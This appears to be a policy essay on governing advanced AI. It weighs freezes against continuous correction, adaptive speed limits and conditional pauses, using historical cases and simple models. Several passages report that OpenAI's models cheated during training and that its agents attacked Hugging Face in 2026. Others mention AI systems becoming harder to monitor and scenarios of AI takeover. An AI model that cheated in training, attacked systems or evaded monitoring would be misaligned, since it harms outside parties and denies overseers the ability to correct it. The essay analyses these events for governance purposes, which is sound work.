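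Mirror life is the most serious challenge to adaptive governance, the idea that governments should watch a technology and correct it as they learn. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that this approach offers little protection because there are few reliable early warning signs. Reacting afterwards could be too late, since containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it, and to work openly with China, because secrecy would increase the suspicion that starts a race.

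Sceptics question how dangerous mirror life would be. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that some mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should still work. *Mirror Life*, an essay on the science-blog archive Rogue Scholar, argues that moratoria since recombinant DNA have followed a pattern in which "the disasters never arrived, but the benefits did". It recommends safeguards and close monitoring instead. The pattern is weak evidence, because the precautions may have prevented some disasters, and if a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be around to record it.

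Even people who agree that mirror life is dangerous disagree about where research should stop. A key step toward a mirror cell would be a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, which could also help to manufacture medicines. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, told Science Focus that the line should be well short of the final bad outcome, so that a small violation does not cause a disaster. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a terrorist could probably not create mirror life from scratch, but might manage the last few steps if respectable laboratories had already done the rest. On that view, scientists should accept losing some useful research.

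Oehm thinks the debate over mirror life is easier than most because mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria "are not very useful, but very dangerous". AI is harder to divide this way, since much of what makes a system dangerous also makes it worth paying for.

### How AI compares

Weak demand best distinguishes the restrictions that held from those that failed. Hardly anyone needed an edited embryo, and most countries saw little use for biological weapons. The Soviet Union, which did see a use for them, cheated on the ban. AI has strong commercial and military demand, so in this respect it resembles nuclear weapons, except that it also offers large profits.

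Grace answers that an uncontrolled superintelligence is among the technologies with no value, because nobody benefits from an AI system that destroys the world. People who believe this don't need a treaty to stop them from building it. But, as in Carlsmith's game, anyone who underestimates the risk will still want to.

The nuclear treaty was enforceable because the inputs to nuclear weapons are visible. Without visible inputs, the biological treaty had little chance of catching cheats. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that AI is closer to the biological case. He says that its ingredients are spread across the world economy, and that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips within a year of American attempts to prevent it. He understates how much the largest training runs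 depend on huge data centres and a few chip factories, but he is right about algorithms and talent, which inspectors can't count.

A technology is also easier to control when few actors can develop it. In 1975 many of the leading gene-splicing researchers could meet in one conference centre. Only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can now build the most advanced AI, but falling costs will let more developers reach the same level. Even a few actors may not trust each other, as happened in the Baruch Plan talks, which depended mainly on two governments.

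People are less likely to break restrictions on a technology when they have a good substitute for it. Embryo screening, weakened bacteria and American military protection each gave people much of what they wanted by safer means. Narrow AI could do the same for some purposes, such as predicting protein structures. It would be a poor substitute if a company wants a system that can do most office work, or if an army fears its rival will have one.

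The biologists at Asilomar were also able to move from a halt to rules within months, because they could rank experiments by danger and knew roughly what would contain each kind. AI researchers could end a conditional pause in the same way only if they agreed on a safety test, and they have no such test for superintelligence.

AI is also harder to freeze or control because it is useful even when kept secret. A company or army can use a secret AI system to write software or plan attacks for years, whereas He Jiankui gained nothing from his gene-editing experiment until he announced it. In that respect, a hidden AI project would be more like Biopreparat than like He's experiment.

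On balance, nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI. Their history suggests that inspections and bargains between powerful countries can slow the spread of a technology those countries want. None of the six cases shows a lasting halt to a technology that the strongest governments thought they needed.

### Why famous cases can mislead

Six well-known cases are not a random sample. Suppose people have tried to restrict 100 technologies, and the restrictions held for 72 of the 80 that had little appeal but only 5 of the 20 that were very tempting. The overall success rate would be 77%, but anyone trying to restrict a tempting technology should expect a rate nearer 25%.

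Grace tries to avoid this problem by listing only technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value. Her list includes nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering, and she concludes that societies often slow a technology down out of caution. The list is useful evidence that restraint happens, but she was looking for examples of it, and cost has probably held back some of these technologies as much as caution has. Caution can also do a lot of harm. In one of her examples, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

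Failed bans are easy to forget. In 1899 a peace conference in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, at a time when balloons were hard to steer and of little use as bombers. When diplomats renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft were improving, and Germany, France and several other powers refused to sign. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911.

Some apparent successes may be undiscovered failures. A study of arms control written in 1985 could reasonably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the best evidence against it then was a disputed anthrax outbreak. Real successes can also be overlooked, because a restriction that works so well that nobody tries to break it rarely makes the news.

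## Why do critics prefer continuous correction to stopping or total control?

Critics mainly object that people make a new technology safe by noticing and fixing its errors, and that either freezing AI or fully controlling it would make people worse at this. This objection applies even to a freeze that everyone obeyed. Critics also have a practical reason to doubt that a freeze on AI would hold, because past freezes mostly failed when powerful countries wanted the technology.

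Critics argue that nobody knows in advance all the ways AI will go wrong, so any set of rules will contain mistakes, including the rules of a freeze or a licensing authority. Safety then depends on how soon people find mistakes and how easily they can fix them. A freeze slows the discovery of mistakes because researchers have no new systems to learn from. If its designers made it hard to lift, its own mistakes are also hard to fix. Full control leaves one authority to notice mistakes, including its own.

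Someone could think AI extremely dangerous and still accept this argument. The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar view of technology in 1955, when nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate worried him most. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related for anyone to separate, and that most first guesses about their effects were wrong. The only safety available was relative and lay in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgement", in a passage quoted by Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*

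### What should stay constant

The phrase "controlled equilibrium" can mislead, because the technology would keep changing. Negative feedback holds a few things steady by letting others change. For example, a healthy person's temperature stays near 37 degrees because sweating, shivering and blood flow to the skin keep adjusting.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, called the things that must stay within limits "essential variables". In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he compared two ways to protect them. A tortoise's shell blocks almost any blow without the tortoise doing anything. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. If either defence works, an essential variable such as blood volume stays normal, much as if no attack had happened.

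For AI, the essential variables might be people's survival and their ability to change or stop the systems they have built. Both supporters and critics of a freeze would protect these. Critics prefer continuous correction, much as a fencer parries each attack, while supporters want a fixed barrier, like a shell, because they doubt that anyone could out-parry a superintelligence.

### How many responses a regulator needs

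Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on what the fencer's kind of defence can achieve. Suppose nine kinds of disturbance can occur and a regulator has three possible responses. If the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below three. More generally, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby measured all three on a logarithmic scale, which turns the division into a subtraction:

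V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

A regulator also needs enough information to choose the right response. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information. If an authority hears about only a tenth of the problems with AI, more power will not help it tailor a response to the rest.

Critics can use this against full control. An agency that can only approve or refuse a system has two responses to thousands of uses. Hospitals, courts, insurers, companies and ordinary users together have far more responses, and they see problems the agency does not. This is a more exact version of Dean Ball's complaint that a few officials cannot deal with the full variety of situations AI creates.

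But Ashby's law has little force when one response works against many disturbances. Switching off a data centre stops a badly trained model, a stolen one and one that is trying to escape. Ashby recognised that if a single response produces the same outcome for ten different disturbances, the regulator needs only a tenth as many responses. Passive protection also helps, and Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts it as a separate term. A government can also reduce the number of disturbances by freezing new systems. The law is therefore a good argument against making one office approve every use of AI, but a weak one against banning a few activities outright.

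### Why suppressing small failures can backfire

For much of the twentieth century, American foresters put out every wildfire they could. From 1935, the US Forest Service aimed to control each fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Before then, many dry pine forests had burned lightly every decade or so. Without these small fires, brush and young trees built up, and later fires burned hot enough to kill old trees that had survived many earlier fires.

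In *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, the ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996) argued that suppressing a system's natural variation generally makes it less resilient, meaning less able to absorb a shock and keep working. Early success can make this worse, because the managing agency stops monitoring the system and concentrates on controlling it more efficiently, while people come to depend on the control and demand more of it. Holling and Meffe therefore recommended that managers try to keep the kinds and ranges of variation that make the system resilient. They added that command and control assumes a fairly simple problem with clear limits, in which effects are roughly proportional to causes.

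Unused chips and ideas build up during a freeze, like brush in an unburned forest. A regulator that prevented every small AI accident might also forget how to recognise the start of a large one. But a small AI failure reduces the danger only if someone learns from it and changes the system, whereas a small fire does so by burning fuel that would have fed a bigger one. Researchers have also disagreed about what the ecological theory claims. *The Pathology of Command and Control*, a later attempt to formalise it, found that even the works that made it famous stated it inconsistently and informally.

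The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. One of his examples was jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime. A ban on every activity that could trigger a heart attack would forbid jogging and leave people less healthy.

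Wildavsky thought societies relied too much on anticipation, because money spent on preventing the wrong disaster can't be used when a different one arrives. But he accepted that anticipation works well when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. Mirror life comes close to meeting both conditions. Superintelligence meets the second, since not building it would prevent the harm, but experts disagree about how likely the harm is. His distinction therefore does not settle whether to freeze AI, though it supports relying on resilience against the many smaller harms that nobody can predict.

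### A model of late correction

A simple model shows when correction can keep up with a growing risk and when it makes matters worse:

x′(t) = r·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Here x is how far the risk from AI exceeds the level a society has chosen, and x′ is how fast that gap is changing. The gap grows at a yearly rate r, and k is the strength of the correction. Because of the delay τ (tau), today's correction is based on the risk as it was τ years ago. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

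Without any delay, correction works whenever k is greater than r. With a delay, the correction must also arrive soon enough:

τ < arccos(r/k) / √(k² − r²)

The table applies this formula to a gap that would double every year if nobody corrected it, which makes r about 0.69.

| Strength of correction (k) | Longest delay at which correction still works |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 months |
| 1.0 | 13 months |
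| 1.39 | 10 months |
| 3.0 | 5.5 months |
| 6.0 | 3 months |

The stronger the correction, the shorter the delay must be to keep the system stable. Suppose k is 3 and the delay is a year. Officials see year-old readings, so they keep tightening the rules long after the risk has fallen to the chosen level. By the time they notice, the rules are far too strict and block safe and useful systems. They then loosen the rules for too long, and each swing is larger than the last. Someone adjusting a shower with a slow tap can overshoot in both directions in the same way.

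Weaker correction tolerates more delay. As k falls towards r, the longest workable delay approaches 1/r, or about 17 months in this example. If the delay is longer than that, no strength of correction works, because any correction gentle enough to avoid wild swings is too weak to stop the growth.

A government that needs two years to pass a law therefore cannot control this risk by legislation alone. It could do so only if the risk grew by less than 65% a year instead of 100%, and even then the government would have little room for error in choosing k. If AI progress keeps accelerating, r will rise and the tolerable delay will shrink.

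The model supports critics' claim that heavy control based on old information can destabilise what it is meant to steady, especially when an authority has great powers and slow procedures. It also supports the claim by advocates of a freeze that correction cannot cope with unlimited speed. It suggests giving the strongest powers to whoever can act fastest. A company can withdraw an AI model within days, so it can safely respond much more forcefully than a legislature that acts every few years.

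The equation assumes that a gap below the chosen level of risk grows in the same way as a gap above it, although a little too much caution need not lead to more. It also reduces many risks to one number, assumes that officials can measure that number, and includes no level of risk at which everyone dies.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of the critics' case about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In the model's terms, they think r is small enough for ordinary institutions to keep up.

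"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products. It argues that building and adopting products takes a long time even when invention is fast. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

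Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience instead of pursuing nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI. Such limits would leave fewer companies making models, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products at once. Computer worms in the 2000s similarly exploited the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows. A leak could also defeat nonproliferation entirely if nobody had prepared other defences.

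Critics would put most defences close to where harm occurs. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud, and a browser can block the fraudster's website. Many of the critics' proposals, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not AI is a normal technology.

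Other proposals reduce one danger but increase another. Open models and competing regulators would spread power and help defenders, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Limiting access might help contain one, but would concentrate power among people who might abuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any compromise can avoid this conflict. They favour cautiously spreading access for now and being ready to change course.

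A follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, acknowledges that slow adoption offers less protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company first. For that threat, it relies on defenders having the same tools. Programs that search software for weaknesses have been far better than unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have used them to fix their own systems. The transition was not painless, however, and in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

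The follow-up also accepts that restricting access to a dangerous model can give defenders time to prepare. They would probably gain only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind the best ones, and governments would have to use that time well. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at preparing defences, which takes new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies and is much harder than issuing an order to a few AI companies. They also warn that powers to restrict access can spread to later technologies, citing American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, which courts and officials eventually rolled back. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

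AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims about speed, arguing that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed. AI could also become dangerous before it spreads, because a company can use AI to improve its own AI without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it.

Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system which pursued its goals by theft or other unacceptable means would fail early tests, and that its developer would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's models repeatedly cheated during training, but this did not lead to a correction in time to prevent the attack. But people survived the failure, investigated it and can now learn from it, which is how critics expect safety to improve.

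### Dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sees more danger in AI than the other critics do but shares their dislike of central control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, a planned world that values stability and control.

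Toner applies the label "stasist" to several policies that safety advocates have favoured, including having as few leading AI projects as possible, keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands and licensing the training of advanced models. She does not think concern about AI safety is inherently stasist. In August 2023 she helped to run two workshops on licensing, which concluded that it was not feasible at the time. She also criticises working backwards from a fixed picture of victory, usually one in which a single project builds advanced AI first and somebody decides later what should happen.

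Toner also argues that an AI takeover would end human dynamism, even if the machines kept inventing and trading among themselves. She therefore wants governments to prevent such disasters, but thinks they would still fail if they did so by massively concentrating power. People would then need to find a new equilibrium with room for decentralised experiments and risk-taking.

She supports transparency, independent audits and technologies that defend against other technologies. She also values open models, but wants some precautions before the most advanced ones are released. She says she has no full solution. If some inventions destroy civilisation by default, like the black balls in Bostrom's urn, she thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway. She suspects that many dangerous inventions are dark grey instead of black, meaning that the harm they do depends on how society handles them. That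 is a good reason not to design every policy for the worst case, but it doesn't do much to answer someone who thinks superintelligence is the worst case.

### Acting early in a complex system

Other researchers use complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict, to argue for correction. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI has the typical features of such a system. For example, software that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then shape its next predictions. Failures can also spread in unexpected ways, as when models that produced insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

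Because nobody can foresee all such effects, Kolt and colleagues want governments to keep collecting information and revising their rules. This supports the critics, but Kolt and colleagues do not recommend waiting for proof of harm, because in a complex system the downsides of delay can multiply, while those of early action only add up.

Suppose a software fault affects 100 organisations and the number doubles every week. If a regulator waits five weeks for better evidence, the fault will affect 3,200. If the regulator acts at once and the fault turns out to be harmless, people lose five weeks' use of the software. Pandemic restrictions likewise work best early, before anyone knows exactly how dangerous the disease is.

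Kolt and colleagues therefore think a precautionary rule, which requires developers to show that a system is safe before using it, can sometimes pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The case for such a rule is strongest when a system connects to many others, such as power grids and financial markets, and weakest when it runs in isolation. Continuous correction can thus include severe restrictions based on incomplete evidence, as long as officials keep checking whether they are still needed.

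### A simulation of moderate governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) appears to give numerical support for a middle course. Its simulation tracks human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. A coexistence index summarises them, and is high when the first three are all high and conflict is under control.

| Measure | No governance | Moderate governance | Too much governance |
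|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence index | 0.320 | 0.991 | 0.352 |
| Domination by AI | 0.452 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Conflict | 0.374 | 0.060 | 0.207 |
| Recovery time after a shock | 41.4 | 23.2 | 67.8 |

Moderate governance scores nearly three times as high as heavy governance on the index, largely because of how the index is defined. A high score requires a high level of AI development, so a policy that holds AI back scores low even if people are safe. Heavy governance did exactly as well as moderate governance on domination by AI, which is what supporters of a freeze fear most.

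In another part of the study, Chakraborty ran the simulation from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. About 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7% in a state with little benefit to anyone. The runs that ended in domination averaged 0.513 on the coexistence index, well above the 0.352 for heavy governance without any domination, though few people who fear losing control of AI would agree with that ranking.

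The mathematical theory behind the simulation also assumes much of what critics would need to prove. In its equations, society always changes in ways that raise a combined score for safety, usefulness, reversibility and AI development, minus conflict. Real governments and companies often act in ways that would lower that score. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency, and did not estimate their settings from real data.

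The initial level of AI development had the largest effect on how a run ended. Low or moderate levels usually led to coexistence whatever the initial level of governance, while high levels led to domination. This result is weak support for either side because it comes from the same untested equations. If the same were true in the real world, it would be a reason to act before AI became very advanced, and perhaps to slow it down.

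### When the first error is fatal

Correction cannot help if the first serious error kills the people who would have corrected it. In the delay model, this can happen even when correction would eventually have worked. Suppose the risk starts one unit above the chosen level, the gap doubles every year, and officials can do nothing about it for the first ten months. If k is 1.39, the gap reaches about 1.8 units before it starts to fall. If a gap of 1.5 units is enough to cause extinction, everyone dies before officials can respond. They would have had to start within seven months.

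Nielsen has a related worry about "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Society can defend itself against some of them, for instance by making people immune to a virus before anyone releases it. But there may be no defence against others except to avoid the research that leads to them. He thinks people will probably discover some recipes for ruin one day if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

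Critics can reply that most AI failures can be corrected, and that a policy designed only for fatal errors would make society worse at handling the rest. They are right about most failures, but a government could forbid only the experiments whose failure nobody could correct. The hard cases are systems whose developers may not know whether a failure could be corrected until they have built them.

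### A freeze can be part of a feedback system

A feedback system can also use a freeze as one of its responses, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. If a leading American share index falls 7% in a day, trading usually stops for 15 minutes. Regulators extended such rules to individual shares after the Flash Crash of 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention circuit breakers as a sensible response to that crash.

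In the delay model, a freeze that stops the risk from growing sets the growth rate r to zero. Correction can then work with any delay, as long as it is gentle enough. With a two-year delay, for example, any correction strength k below about 0.79 works, whereas no k works if the risk doubles every year. A freeze can therefore give slow institutions the time they need, but only if the risk stops growing. It may not if secret projects continue or existing systems become more dangerous.

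The critics' objection is therefore strongest against a freeze that ignores new evidence, such as a permanent ban with no procedure for review. It is much weaker against a conditional pause, because evidence determines when the pause starts and ends. An adaptive speed limit goes further by setting an adjustable cap on how far developers can scale up AI in each period.

### Dynamism needs time

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, questions whether dynamism can survive very fast change. Replying to Toner, he accepts that stasis is a danger but points out that Postrel's dynamic society depends on commitments that people can understand, enforce and expect to last. It also depends on groups being able to develop their own rules within a broader framework. Both take time, and people have less of it when technology keeps changing what is possible.

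Manheim compares this to repeated games, in which players can learn to cooperate if the rules stay the same for long enough. If the rules keep changing, the players may not even know which game they are in. He also draws on biology, where random mutations help a species adapt, but too many at once are harmful, and the best mutation rate is lower for more complex organisms.

He does not want planners to choose an ideal speed for all technology. He would let people build houses, power stations and transport much faster, since their effects are fairly predictable, and reserve extreme caution for a few technologies that could change everything at once. He thinks people should actively and collectively choose whether to build AI smarter than humans, and that those most willing to take risks should not make that choice alone.

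The critics' own examples partly support his argument. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, societies have had more than a century to work out standards for safe transport, and in the early decades few people thought car makers were responsible for safety. Insurers need years of claims to price a risk fairly, and courts need a series of cases to decide who should pay for it. If AI systems change substantially every few months, the evidence insurers and courts gather may be out of date before they can use it. Slowing AI down might then be the only way to give decentralised correction a chance to work.

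## What would a policy of continuous correction look like?

If AI has to slow down so that courts, insurers and regulators can keep up, somebody must decide how fast is too fast and keep revising that decision. A policy for doing this needs five parts, all familiar from running a dam.

| Part | At a dam | In AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The water level | Test results, training compute or reports of incidents |
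| Limit | The top of the dam | The most danger that society will accept |
| Trigger | The level at which the operator opens the gates | A warning sign well short of the limit |
| Actor | The operator | A company, a regulator or a group of governments |
| Condition for resuming | The water falls to a safe level | Evidence that the safeguards work |

The trigger has to come before the limit because responding takes time. If the water rises half a metre an hour and the gates take four hours to work, the operator must open them while the water is still two metres below the top. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute in AI has been growing about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a government that needed six months to halt training would have to start when models had about 30% of the effective compute at the limit. If the doubling time halved, it would have to start at about 9%.

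Most AI proposals specify some of these parts and leave the others for later. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

### Adaptive speed limits

The most precise version of continuous correction is the adaptive speed limit that MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose in *Technology Speed Limits*. They study a government regulating a firm whose technology may turn out to be beneficial or dangerous. The government revises the limit each period as evidence arrives.

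People can learn about the technology by doing or by waiting. They learn by doing when the firm scales the technology up and its effects appear. This is risky because the technology's level can never go down in the model, so society has to live with any danger it discovers this way. They learn by waiting while the level stays fixed, which delays the benefits. Some discoveries need both, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a drug for years.

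The firm's interests differ from society's. Let θ be 1 if the technology is beneficial and 0 if it is dangerous, and let l be its level. Society's payoff in each period is v(θ, l), which starts at zero, rises with l if the technology is beneficial and falls with l if it is dangerous. The firm's payoff is

u(θ, l) = g(v(θ, l))

where g is increasing and convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and g(0) = 0. The firm therefore gives more weight to gains, relative to losses, than society does. This could be because other people suffer part of the harm, or because the firm gets an outsized share of the gains. The firm may also know things that the government does not.

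The government can use taxes, subsidies and bans, and can base them on everything the firm has done so far. It wants the rule with the best worst case, whatever the firm knows and however eager it is. To set the speed limit, it works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. It chooses levels l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … that maximise

E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ v(θ, lₜ)]

where β makes later periods count for less. Those levels become the caps. The firm can do what it likes below the cap, without tax or subsidy, and may not exceed it.

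### A three-year example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI technology is dangerous. The firm can run it at level 0, 1 or 2 for three years.

| Level | Yearly value to society if safe | If dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | −20 |

If the technology is dangerous and has reached level 1, there is a 50% chance of a clear warning at the start of the second year, and another 50% chance at the start of the third. A safe technology never produces a warning, and nobody learns anything at level 0. The firm gets all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm. For simplicity, later years count as much as the first.

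In the first year, level 1 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to society and level 2 is worth 2.4 − 4 = −1.6, so the government sets the cap at 1. If the second year starts without a warning, the chance of danger falls to 1 in 9, or 11%. Moving to level 2 would gain society 2 a year if the technology is safe and lose it 19 if not. The move is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 2/21, or 9.5%, so the cap stays at 1. If the third year also starts without a warning, the chance falls to 1 in 17, or 6%, and the government raises the cap to 2. After any warning the cap stays at 1, because the firm cannot return to level 0.

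| Rule | Expected value to society over three years |
|---|---|
| Total ban | 0 |
| No limit, so the firm goes straight to level 2 | −4.8 |
| Permanent cap at level 1 | 1.8 |
| Cap rises in year 2 unless there is a warning | 1.2 |
| Cap rises in year 3 unless there is a warning | 2.45 |

The adaptive cap does best, but raising it a year too early is worse than never raising it.

### What the two theorems prove

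The first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. If the firm knows nothing that the government doesn't, no rule can do better than the government running the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than 2.45 in the example. The speed limit guarantees 2.45 because anything extra the firm knows can only help.

In the third year, for instance, the firm would stay at level 1 only if it thought the chance of danger was above 51%, while society would want it to stay there at any chance above 9.5%. So whenever the firm stops short of the cap, society is better off. If the firm had a private test that caught half of the remaining dangerous cases, the expected value to society would rise to about 2.9.

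A tax above the cap cannot offer the same guarantee, because a tax high enough to deter one firm might not deter another that expected larger profits. The drawback of the guarantee is that even a firm that correctly believes its technology is safe has to wait.

According to the second theorem, if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among the rules with the best worst case, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent. This means that the government never has a reason to replace it later.

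If the government added a bonus of 2 for a firm that reached level 2 in the third year, the worst case would be no worse. But a firm that privately knew the technology was dangerous would now go up to level 2, because the bonus would cancel its share of the harm. When the third year arrived, the government would do better to withdraw the bonus, so the policy would not be time-consistent. Time-consistency is useful in practice because one government usually can't stop the next from changing the rules.

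### What the model assumes

The model's biggest assumption is that the government can see the technology's level and enforce the cap. The model also includes only one firm, so no competitor can overtake that firm while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

They also assume that a single number can measure how far the technology has advanced. AI has no such number, since compute is only a proxy. The assumption that nobody can reverse the technology holds for published model weights, but not for models that companies can still withdraw.

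In the model, no catastrophe ends learning. A very large harm at high levels can represent extinction, but including it changes the best policy. If the harm to society at level 2 were more than 33 a year instead of 20, the cap in the example would stay at 1 throughout. An adaptive speed limit can therefore turn into a freeze if the evidence isn't good enough to justify raising the cap.

In the basic model, the government waits only to learn. Safety research could also make a dangerous technology safe in the meantime, which gives the government a second reason to wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that both theorems still hold in this case, even if making the technology safe is harder at higher levels.

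In the 2 June 2026 version, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. Under an adaptive limit, officials would treat the attack as new evidence and might lower the next cap.

### Pausing after a warning or waiting for approval

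A conditional pause stops work only after a danger sign, whereas staged approval stops it at each stage until someone shows that the next stage is safe. Joe Carlsmith's proposal that a neutral third party should certify a company's safety case would be a form of staged approval if the certification were repeated before every large step.

The two policies differ most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose a test is inconclusive for 30% of models. Among the rest, it catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

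| | Conditional pause | Staged approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that go ahead | 44% | 14% |
| Safe models held back | 7% | 37% |

Staged approval lets through about a third as many dangerous models but holds back five times as many safe ones, so it makes most sense for the few steps where nobody could correct a failure. The UK AI Security Institute has found that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. If that continues, more tests will be inconclusive and the choice between the two policies will matter more.

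A policy can also use both. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes thresholds beyond which development must halt, along with formal checkpoints. Staff would report at regular intervals, when training reached certain amounts of compute, and when they detected worrying capabilities. Both leaders and technical staff could start an emergency pause. It makes sense to give technical staff this power because they are likely to see a problem first, and leaders have more to lose commercially by stopping.

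Companies have sometimes paused without agreeing on a trigger in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But an attack on another company is a late warning, and the models' cheating in training would have been a better trigger.

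### Building the means to slow down

Several proposals from 2026 would prepare governments to slow AI if they later decide to. In the broadest, *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to regulate. They think AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, and competent institutions take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the danger is obvious.

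Their list includes reports from AI companies to government, independent audits, whistleblower protection, better security for model weights and higher pay for government experts. They also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. Most of this would cost companies little. For example, under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on such preparation, even with a 95% chance of wasting it.

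One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the officials, and that most of their proposals are ways to gather information, a power that is harder to abuse than the power to give orders. Because of the risk of abuse, they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they point out that a government might need the same powers in a real AI emergency.

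Another objection is that agencies, though faster than legislatures at updating rules, involve the public less. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off and argue that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic, undemocratic action in a crisis. They also argue that private regulators, which some people prefer, would still need someone in government to license and supervise them.

Their case for preparation is strong, but it depends on having enough time. They wrote in April 2026 that building capacity would take years, and METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They acknowledge that preparation alone would not be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing.

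#### Anthropic's offer

Anthropic took a similar position on 4 June 2026. It said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly pause the most advanced AI development, and that it would research the systems needed to do so. It expected to slow down or pause its own development if those systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

This offer specifies who would act and a condition for joining, but no measurement, trigger or limit. Anthropic admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that countries took decades to build earlier systems for verifying arms agreements. It thought a single company could pause immediately, but doing so would mostly change which company led.

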